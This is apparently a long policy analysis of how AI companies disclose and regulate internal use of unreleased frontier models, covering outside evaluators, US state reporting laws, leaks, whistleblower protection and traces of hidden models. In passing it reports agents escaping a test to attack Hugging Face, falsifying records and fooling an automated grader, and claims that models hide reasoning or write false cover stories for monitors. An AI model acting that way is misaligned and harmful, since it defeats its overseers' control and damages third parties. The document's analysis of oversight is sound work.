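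Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for a review instead. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. It wrote that the misalignment section was largely faithful, but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for entirely removing one of the incidents most informative about alignment, when a less detailed account would have been safe to publish. Anthropic accepted these criticisms as fair and published them with the report.

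The exercise was worth doing because few human reviewers could read so much so fast. But it can't replace an independent review, since the report is about whether models like Mythos 5 are trustworthy. Anthropic had a better arrangement the year before, when it gave METR all the redacted text from its pilot report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

Preparing for outside review can itself help a company find incidents it missed. After finding its three break-ins, Anthropic (2026) was collecting records to share with METR in August when it discovered that its first search had missed some records. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had therefore rated that model's risk in February without knowing about the incident. After the August discovery, it widened its search to about 481 million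 records.

Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since each given METR access to their most capable internal models for its 2026 assessment of the risks of internal use, the first comparison of this kind.

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company instead of visiting occasionally and have access to its unreleased models and records. OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. In November it agreed to let four outside evaluators use internal models, which is a real step but only part of what embedded evaluation involves. An evaluator who could use Model 2 might discover that it was better at hacking than Anthropic thought. To discover that contractors' conversations bypassed the filters, the evaluator would also need access to the company's settings and records, and permission to investigate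 anything odd that was not on the agenda.

The advantage of a permanent presence inside the company is clearest in OpenAI's case. Wijk and colleagues arrived only after the attack on Hugging Face. An embedded evaluator could have been on site on 27 June, when staff decided to let the test continue, and could have asked them to explain the decision while they could still change it.

### Disclosing progress during training

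All of these checks begin once a model exists. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) turns to an earlier stage, the disclosure of progress in training. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the next three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

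Such a figure would be useful because developers can calculate it throughout training, long before staff use the model for research. It also keeps falling as the model's predictions improve, whereas a test the model has already passed can't measure further improvement. If a company reported a sudden drop, outsiders could ask about its plans for the model before it acted on them.

It would have serious limits as a warning. Perplexities are comparable only if the models predict the same text, divided into tokens in the same way. Much of what makes a model good at long research tasks comes from later training that rewards success, which can greatly improve an agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Model 2's small lead on a general index and larger lead on CoBench suggest how much a single number could leave out. A company might also have trained the model on the text used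 for the measurement. An embedded evaluator could prevent this by choosing newly written text and watching the calculation.

### Secrets, security and dependence

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. Rivals could learn a good deal about a company's strategy from the share of its computing that goes to internal research, and a sudden increase might lead them to speed up. Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish rounded or relative figures and give auditors the exact ones under confidentiality agreements. They would also let a company explain to auditors how an internal model is related to its public ones, then tell the public after a short delay. These measures address most of the companies' concerns. Anthropic has already revealed that it has a better research model than the ones it sells, which is probably more interesting to a competitor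 than the number of people allowed to use that model.

The security objection is stronger, and it rules out publishing full details of monitoring. Anthropic removed its monitors' specific weaknesses from the public report partly to keep them out of future training data, where a model could learn them. Charnock and colleagues usefully distinguish methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe safely, from safeguards that catch violations, which it may have to describe only in outline. But the need to hide details from the public and future models doesn't justify hiding them from a vetted reviewer. Anthropic also redacted its caveats on six of ten measures against theft without identifying the six, so readers can't tell which protections to doubt.

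A harder problem is that evaluators depend on the companies they assess. The company grants them access, decides what they see and can decline to invite them back. OpenAI, for example, kept its own earlier response out of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. Evaluators can still criticize a company's work, as METR did with the February report, but they may say nothing about subjects they never get to examine.

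A few contract terms would reduce the problem. The contract could let the evaluators publish their conclusion without the company's approval, after removing details that would help an attacker. It could also let them publish a list of what they requested but did not receive. A fixed length for the contract would protect them from losing access after an unwelcome finding. None of these terms would require the company to reveal a secret to the public, so secrecy would not be a reason to refuse them.

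Disclosure could also discourage companies from looking for failures. Anthropic published its own partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, but The Next Web found no comparable account from any rival. Those rivals may have better safeguards, or they may not have searched 133 million conversations for an embarrassing problem. As long as reporting is voluntary, the company that searches hardest can look the most careless. Requiring every company to test each route to its models, and to report how it tested them, would reduce that disadvantage.

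## What the law requires companies to report about internal use

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI companies to send a state office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York and Illinois will require the same from January 2027, and the EU's AI Act covers some internal use under broader rules. But none of the state laws would, by itself, have required Anthropic to tell the public about Model 2, and OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face breach to California.

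The state columns below are based on California's *SB 53* (2025), New York's *A. 9449*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU column is based on Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper's analysis in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
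|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Probably, once a company builds the model into a system for its own use |
| What triggers a report? | Three months passing, or another reasonable schedule the company sets; a critical safety incident | Three months passing, or another schedule the office accepts; a critical safety incident | Three months passing, or another schedule the agency accepts; a critical safety incident | A material change in the model; a serious incident |
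| Who receives it? | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency; for incidents, also the Attorney General | EU regulators |
| Does the public see it? | No, though legislators get anonymised totals on incidents | No, with the same exception | No, but companies must publish a redacted audit from 2028 | Reports go to regulators |
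| Who can check it? | Nobody independent | Nobody independent | Outside auditors, from 2028 | Regulators, who can request more documents |
| When did it take effect? | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |

### Which companies and models the state laws cover

The three state laws share most of their wording. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before, have to send summaries about internal use.

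That revenue test covers OpenAI and Anthropic, but it can miss a company that keeps all its models internal, because such a company has little to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to make only one product, could train a model far above the computing threshold without having to submit summaries while its revenue stayed low, though it would still have to report critical incidents. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but switched to California's revenue test when it amended its law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

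Companies must publish a report on a new model when they "deploy" it, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving a model to outside testers for evaluation does not count. Anthropic's April release of Mythos Preview to partners appears to meet the definition, although the public could not buy the model. Only Anthropic's staff had access to Model 2, so this duty did not apply to it.

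Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they handle risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that the laws set no minimum standard for these practices. But a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which may encourage cautious lawyers to promise less. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

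### California's confidential summaries

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law does not specify what a summary should contain. Its wording suggests that a company with no new assessment has nothing to send, although the company's framework must explain how it assesses such risks.

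The office has one AI science adviser to review these documents, according to Transformer. An earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but legislators dropped that requirement after fierce opposition from companies. The official reason for confidentiality is that publishing the information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to hide an unrepaired weakness in a company's monitoring, but not to hide how many internal models the company assessed, if any.

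Even if a summary is worrying, the office cannot order the company to hand over the full assessment or stop using the model. It must also let only staff who need the information see the summary. SB 53 lets the office pass incident reports and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The clause does not mention summaries of internal use, so it is unclear whether the office may share those too. New York avoided this problem by naming the summaries in its clause.

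California's Attorney General can sue a company that fails to file a required report or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law protects statements made reasonably and in good faith, so it might cover Anthropic's mistaken assurance about its biological-weapons filters. A summary that repeated the mistake would still have misinformed the office.

The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every 18 minutes at its April 2026 revenue rate of $30 billion a year. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York had originally planned fines of up to $30 million, as Morrison Foerster notes, which is less than nine hours of Anthropic's revenue at that rate. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry a company more than the fine.

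SB 53 also does not apply when it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with the federal government. If the Defense Department hired a company to develop a model and the contract barred the company from describing the model to state officials, California might receive no summary. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a Defense Department contract by May 2027, when its best models are already secret, so the exception could matter most when a model is most powerful.

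### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

Mackenzie Arnold, an AI policy lawyer, concluded that the breach seemingly would not be reportable under any of the three state laws, according to Transformer. All three laws use the same four definitions of a critical safety incident.

| Critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that causes death or injury | No. The agents took code and data, and there were no reported injuries |
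| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No. AI agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision, but the known damage was far too small |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but without reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly |

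The last definition excludes tests designed to provoke deception. ExploitGym tested hacking, so it is unclear whether this exclusion applies. The agents' falsified records and attempts to fool the grader might count as deception, but the grader was automated, and OpenAI found little sign that the agents tried to deceive people. The company could also argue that cheating on a test does not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

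Arnold is probably right, though the deception clause makes the case closer than the verdict suggests. The answer for each law is as follows.

- **California:** probably not reportable. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days after discovering it. OpenAI found its link to the attack on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 4 August. It told the public on 21 July.
- **New York:** not reportable, because the law was not yet in force. Even if it had been, the definition would probably have excluded the breach. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had 72 hours, until 23 July.
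- **Illinois:** the same result as in New York, except that any report would also have gone to the Attorney General.
- **EU:** probably reportable by a company that had signed the code of practice. According to Kwon and Casper, the code requires reports of "serious cybersecurity breaches" even if the company never releases the model.

The EU case is stronger because the attack involved versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without their usual safeguards, according to Transformer, as well as an unreleased prototype.

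A shorter deadline helps only if the law covers early warnings. If the 27 June alarm had been a reportable incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. California's 15-day deadline would have passed on 12 July, during the attack. Under the actual definitions, OpenAI probably had nothing to report in June either.

Other laws may still apply after an attack. In November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of being a public nuisance, a claim that does not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. But the lawsuit came four months after the attack, so it could not replace an early report.

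### What counts as internal use

Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. One is that it is unclear which uses the rules cover. In California and New York, a company's framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither state's law defines the word. If 20 researchers try a model in January, 300 engineers use it in March, and by May it writes most of the code that trains its successor, the company can decide for itself when extensive use began.

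This gap is narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest. The statutes mention extensive use only in the rule about frameworks, whereas Kwon and Casper describe it as the threshold that triggers regulation. The duty to send summaries applies to any assessment of internal use, even use by those 20 researchers.

The gap is wider in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. It would prohibit companies from deploying models that do not comply, but it defines deployment as letting a model out of the developer's custody. A company that kept a model for its own research would not violate the prohibition, even if the model was dangerous.

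The EU exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover a model that helps develop commercial AI, but they acknowledge that important boundaries of the law remain untested.

Legislators could base the reporting duty on what a model does, such as writing training code or working with sensitive systems. This would target the dangerous uses, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of them. Kwon and Casper suggest a threshold for the total computing power used to run a model instead. That would be easier to verify, but it might cover a harmless model that staff use all day and miss a dangerous one they use for an hour.

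### Models that change between reports

The second gap comes from assessing a model at fixed times while staff keep changing it. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that passes an assessment in January. Its developer then trains it further each day, gives it new tools and connects it to other systems. By March it may be able to do much more, but no single change met the company's own definition of a substantial modification.

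If a model improved by 2% a week, it would be 29% better after a 13-week quarter (1.02 to the 13th power), even though the company might truthfully describe every weekly change as minor. Staff can also make several versions of one model, which then develop differently.

Under the EU's code, a company should reassess a model when it changes materially, for example because it gets more tools. This rule suits internal models better than a fixed date, but the company still judges whether the change was material.

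The events at OpenAI show how much can happen between two quarterly reports. By 26 May, staff had noticed agents leaving notes and reaching the internet, and the attack on Hugging Face began 46 days later. A company that filed its quarterly summary in mid-May would not have owed another until August.

### Regulators who do not know what to ask

The third gap Kwon and Casper identify is that regulators depend on companies to tell them which internal models exist. Customers and outside researchers can examine and complain about public models, but not models they have never seen.

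The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced AI. But if a company secretly trained such a model for its own research, officials would not know to demand the records that would show the company was covered. The department would have no reason to inspect the model until an employee spoke out or the model caused trouble.

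New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register and renew every two years. Illinois requires annual renewal. Registration identifies the companies but not their internal models. It adds little for the leading companies, since officials already know that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models. Before Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an official would have needed to know it existed to ask about it.

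New York's office may be able to close more of this gap because it can write new reporting rules without waiting for another law. It could ask companies to list every frontier model their staff use, when they started using it, and what work it does, so that officials would have specific details to ask about.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, auditors will have access to unredacted material, and companies may not make auditors' pay depend on the result. Transformer points out that auditors will check whether a company follows its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough.

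Auditors could still discover a misleading account of internal use. SB 315 puts the summaries and the ban on false statements in the same section as the framework, and auditors must check compliance with the whole section, so they could compare a summary with the assessment behind it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties both begin in January 2028. The law sets no separate start date for the internal-use summaries, so these appear to begin in 2027. Until the audits begin, Illinois officials will be in much the same position as California's.

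### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

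The accord could lead to outside audits sooner than Illinois law will, and those audits could cover companies' operations across the country. But violating the accord, for instance by withholding an internal model from an auditor, is not in itself illegal. Illinois can fine a company that fails to get an audit, and it bars auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit.

### The case for light rules

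The best argument for light rules is that nobody yet knows which measurements give a good warning of danger. Anthropic's tests of automated research are already out of date, and a legislature would take much longer than a company to replace a test it had written into law. SB 53 allows for this uncertainty by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes.

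Strict rules could also slow ordinary research. Exempting that research is difficult because, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge, staff often test a model and use it at the same time.

The filings also create a security risk, because someone who stole them might learn which company has a dangerous model and where its safeguards are weak. From January, three state offices could hold similar documents, and a leak from any of them could help rivals or foreign governments. This is a serious objection to sending regulators full test results, but a weaker objection to sending brief summaries.

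Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, answered the general case against regulating AI by comparing it with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made safer without banning them, according to the Daily Herald. The comparison supports having some rules but doesn't show how strict they should be.

Reporting does not require the government to approve each experiment. Kwon and Casper note that regulators already handle secrets in banking, nuclear power and medicine. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and state inspectors could likewise read a company's full assessment on its premises without taking a copy. Illinois already lets companies impose such conditions on their auditors. This would answer much of the security objection and let officials check a company's summary against the full assessment.

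The lack of evidence is also a reason to collect more reports. If companies have to report only deaths, billion-dollar losses and some deception, regulators will learn little from less serious failures. A better rule would require companies to file a confidential report within 72 hours whenever a model reaches a system it was not allowed to reach. That rule would have covered the GitHub post, the June alarm and the Hugging Face breach.

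That rule would produce many more reports. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. One adviser would struggle to investigate that many cases while also reading every company's summaries, so the state would have to hire more technical staff.

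## The staff accounts of November 2026 and whether a model can be kept secret

California's emergency office must keep companies' summaries of internal risk confidential, so the public learns about unreleased models from other sources. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published an article by Mills, who had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. These people described unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer thought the companies could safely release them.

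### What the sources described

The sources said that recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers. The models had not yet surpassed people in nearly every field, but in internal tests they had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

Part of the trouble came from reinforcement learning, because a more capable model finds better ways to cheat for its rewards. The sources also claimed that the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for their monitors. This goes beyond OpenAI's published finding that GPT-6 Astra revealed less in its written reasoning than its predecessor. A plausible false account might lead a monitor to conclude that nothing is wrong, whereas missing reasoning at least signals a need to check elsewhere.

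Some staff thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and give customers only products built on them. Researchers warned that internal testing and use would still carry risks, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

As with Mythos Preview, keeping the models inside the company would hinder criminals but leave staff working with models they could not reliably control. It would also prevent outside researchers from testing the models directly. A chemist using a product built on such a model could judge its chemistry, but not how it behaves when given more freedom. Stopping training would do more to address the control problem, at least for models that do not exist yet, but a company that stopped alone might soon fall behind its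 competitors.

In the replies Mills quotes, the companies do not dispute that stronger models exist. An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned delays to pre-training, the first long stage of training, for a recent model. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had also delayed the release of a new model, and that a delay to pre-training was six weeks or more.

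### What is known without the unnamed sources

Public evidence supports some of these claims much better than others.

| Claim | Support from published work or named people | What depends on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies have stronger models than they sell | Both have published mathematical results from unreleased models | That the models are "far more powerful" in general |
| The models are hard to control in tests | Both companies have admitted that models under test broke into real systems | That the newest models are harder to control, and how often they misbehave |
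| Models hide or fake their reasoning | OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was less informative than its predecessor's | That the newest models write cover stories |
| The companies are debating whether to stop | Pachocki publicly proposed a limit on the most powerful systems on 22 November | That the debate includes ending public releases of frontier models |
| Executives may put profit before safety | Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October accused it of putting its corporate interests first, which the company disputes | That other employees share this fear |

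More than two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same dispute. But some of them work outside the two companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so "many employees" could mean a small minority or most of the research staff.

Senior people at the companies have also raised the general worry publicly, so it does not depend on anonymous sources. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It is reasonable to believe that the companies have stronger models and trouble controlling them, but how much stronger the models are and how serious the trouble is remain uncertain.

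### The leaked memo in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times* in October 2027. The resulting story differs from the Axios article mainly in how much evidence it contains.

| | The memo in AI 2027 | The Axios article |
|---|---|---|
| What the reporter had | An internal document and test results | Interviews with more than two dozen people |
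| What the public learned | Agent-4's skill at bioweapons, persuasion and office work, and the signs that it was misaligned | That stronger models existed, were hard to control and had divided the staff |
| How late | About a month after staff began using Agent-4, and nine months after OpenBrain began withholding its best models | Unknown |
| What followed | A public backlash, subpoenas from Congress, foreign demands for a pause and a government committee to oversee OpenBrain | Demands from lawmakers for oversight and testimony, and a brief fall in Anthropic's shares |

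The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at AI companies had begun to change in June, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. That would put the delay at about five months, but it is only one person's impression.

Leaked documents let outsiders raise specific objections. In the podcast episode *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticised a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating. He pointed out, for example, that a government order to stop training would expire after 45 days. The interviews in Axios don't let anyone examine the unreleased models in the same way.

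Congress may be able to obtain more. Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded to the article by saying Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. In August he and dozens of other members had asked both companies about their security lapses, and he found both replies insufficient (Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). From 3 January 2027, Democrats will control both houses and their subpoena power (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

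A subpoena could produce test results and sworn testimony instead of a voluntary letter. But the planned inquiries listed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cover data centres, surveillance, chip exports and much else, so internal models will have to compete for attention. In AI 2027, Congress issues subpoenas immediately, yet in one of the two endings OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

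### Why a secret would probably get out

The more people know a secret, the harder it is to keep. Suppose *n* people know about a model and each has a chance *p* of revealing it in any month. If they decide independently, the chance that the secret lasts *m* months is

(1 − *p*)^(*n* × *m*)

OpenBrain withholds its best models for nine months before the memo leaks. The table uses invented values of *p* to compare the 200 employees in OpenBrain's silo with a company of 3,000 people. AI 2027 compares OpenBrain's security in early 2026 to that of a company this size.

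| Who knows | Chance that each person reveals it in a month | Chance that the secret lasts nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 200 people | 1 in 10,000 | 84% |
| 3,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | 7% |

A small silo helps a great deal to keep a model secret if its members are loyal, but not if they are frightened. They know the most about the danger, so they may have the strongest reasons to speak. The formula also leaves out the chance that one alarming event could make many people talk at once.

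Secrets can also spread through friendships between employees of different companies. As late as May 2027, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share homes with staff from other AI companies, and many of its technical secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests using such ties deliberately. Staff asked to build a less readable kind of model could call friends at a rival and ask whether they would refuse too. Secrets that spread this way might reach rivals long before they reach the public.

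Investors also want to know what a company's best models can do, and a company that needs their money has good reason to tell them. Anthropic has had many more investors to satisfy since it became a listed company in November 2026. Investors may be less interested in who reviews the code a model writes or how long the model works without supervision.

Accidental leaks are harder to prevent than deliberate ones because nobody has to decide to talk. Documents about Mythos Preview, including a draft of Anthropic's announcement, became public in March 2026. Staff had started using the model on 24 February, so its existence stayed secret for at most five weeks after that.

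Foreign spies may also learn about a model, as they do in AI 2027, but they have no reason to tell the public. In November, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) included a headline about a Saudi national charged in connection with bugging OpenAI.

### Why a secret might last

Companies can reduce leaks by telling fewer people and increasing the penalties for talking. Employees who break a confidentiality agreement risk their money and career. The penalties can be more severe for people with security clearances, which OpenBrain's staff need from May 2027, because revealing classified information can be a crime. Clearances also allow officials to exclude people who seem likely to object.

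A secret can survive a leak if people don't believe what leaked. In AI 2027, most academics, politicians and journalists still underestimate AI progress in May 2027, partly because few of them have used the newest models and partly because talk of superintelligence sounds like science fiction. A real reader, commenting on Slashdot, had a different reason for doubt and wondered whether the companies were "recycling" the claim that their next model was too amazing to release.

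The commenter's explanation fits a press release better than it fits staff who accuse their own executives of underestimating the danger. The suspicion is still understandable, because a warning about a model's power also advertises the model. Repeated alarms could make people ignore a justified one.

### Hiding a model, its abilities or its use

Much of the disagreement about secrecy comes from treating it as a single problem. A company may fail to hide that a model exists but still hide what the model can do or how staff use it.

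The existence of a strong model is the hardest of these to hide for long, because many people help to train the model and a single sentence can reveal that it exists. Mythos Preview's existence leaked within weeks, and Anthropic disclosed Model 2 voluntarily.

Outsiders have more trouble judging a model's abilities, as rumours about Anthropic's cryptography work show. News of the work began to leak in late November, after Anthropic presented it at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. An unexplained link then made people fear that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks and messaging apps.

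The rumour badly exaggerated a real result. Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to find a new theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the attack beats older methods only with keys far larger than people use in practice.

How staff use a model is the easiest thing to hide, because a model that suggests code to engineers and one that designs its successor can run on the same chips in the same building. People may also see the model every day without understanding what matters about it. For eleven months, Anthropic's contractors used models without the biological-weapons filters, and the company's February risk report missed the problem.

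The most plausible secret is therefore how skilled a known model is at AI research and how much it influences the next model. Most of the argument about secret models would still apply, because outsiders can hardly object to a company letting a model write its successor's training code if they think the model only helps engineers fix bugs.

### What happens to staff who speak

Employees are most likely to correct such a mistake, but they can lose a lot by speaking out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, giving up his right to warn the public, or lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

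That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the dangers they feared were not illegal.

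At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal, but only orally and without details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

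Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he and his colleagues wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

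OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their public letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that press reports did not identify the information or the outside group that received it.

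Koch (2026), who campaigns for AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as evidence that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than itself in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Outsiders have only the two conflicting accounts, which are not enough to establish this.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other staff from talking to outside evaluators. An employee who does not know which conversation broke the rules may avoid such conversations entirely. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing examples of what staff may and may not share with evaluators it has invited, which would not require discussing anyone's case.

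### What the law protects

Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee from dismissal if, before the July attack, the employee had warned a government agency that agents might escape from a test and break into another company. The main federal law that covers warnings about dangers to the public applies only to government employees.

California's SB 53 protects warnings about AI only if the danger meets the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face breach fell far short of that definition. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who is protected. The law covers employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem by chance might not qualify, although other laws still protect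 reports of illegal conduct.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower bar, requiring only that an employee reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

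The bill would be a clear improvement, but a legal right is hard to use when an employer gives another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody outside the company can prove whether the firing was retaliation.

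Staff may do better by acting together. Astral Codex Ten argues that American labour law can protect even two employees who organise over working conditions, and that companies would hesitate to fire dozens of scarce researchers. Such pressure works best before much of the research is automated. AI 2027 estimates that removing every human researcher in June 2027 would only halve OpenBrain's speed.

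### Traces that outsiders can look for

Even if every employee stays silent, a powerful model can leave traces outside the company.

| Trace | What it can reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific result | At least one thing the model can do | Help from experts, a public model given far more computing power, or a system built for one subject |
| Harm to another organisation | That AI agents are operating outside their limits, and sometimes whose they are | Human hackers, or criminals using a public model |
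| Spending | How much the company pays for computing as a whole | More customers, or new data centres built ahead of demand |
| Computing power and electricity | Roughly how many chips the company has and how hard they are working | Serving customers, or training a model for public release |

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof, made with a research version of Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Exame, contributors to Lean and its library Mathlib reported that they had verified the proof. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

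Formal verification is strong evidence that a proof is correct, but it does not show how much of the proof came from Alpöge and how much from Claude. Outsiders also need to know how many attempts failed, because OpenAI's model is far more reliable if it produced 722 good manuscripts from 1,000 attempts than if it needed 100,000. Skill at proofs is only indirect evidence of skill at AI research, where progress often depends on slow experiments.

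The companies also chose to publish these results. A company that wanted to hide its model could withhold its proofs, so a lack of surprising published mathematics would not rule out a hidden model.

Officials sometimes react to results that the public has not seen. The US National Security Agency urged government agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately, after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026). Such a warning suggests that companies know something new, but it does not identify the model or show that the model found the weaknesses unaided.

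A company cannot count on keeping evidence of harm to third parties secret, because the victim may find it first. Hugging Face did find such evidence first, and outside investigators later discovered another incident that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks, according to Koch. The other known targets include a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare website and websites of US government agencies.

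Attacks are a poor guide to how many hidden models exist, because they mostly reveal the badly controlled ones. A model that worked quietly on its successor inside a secure data centre would have no outside victims. Even when there is a victim, the attack may not reveal whether the model behind it was new or a public one with its safeguards removed.

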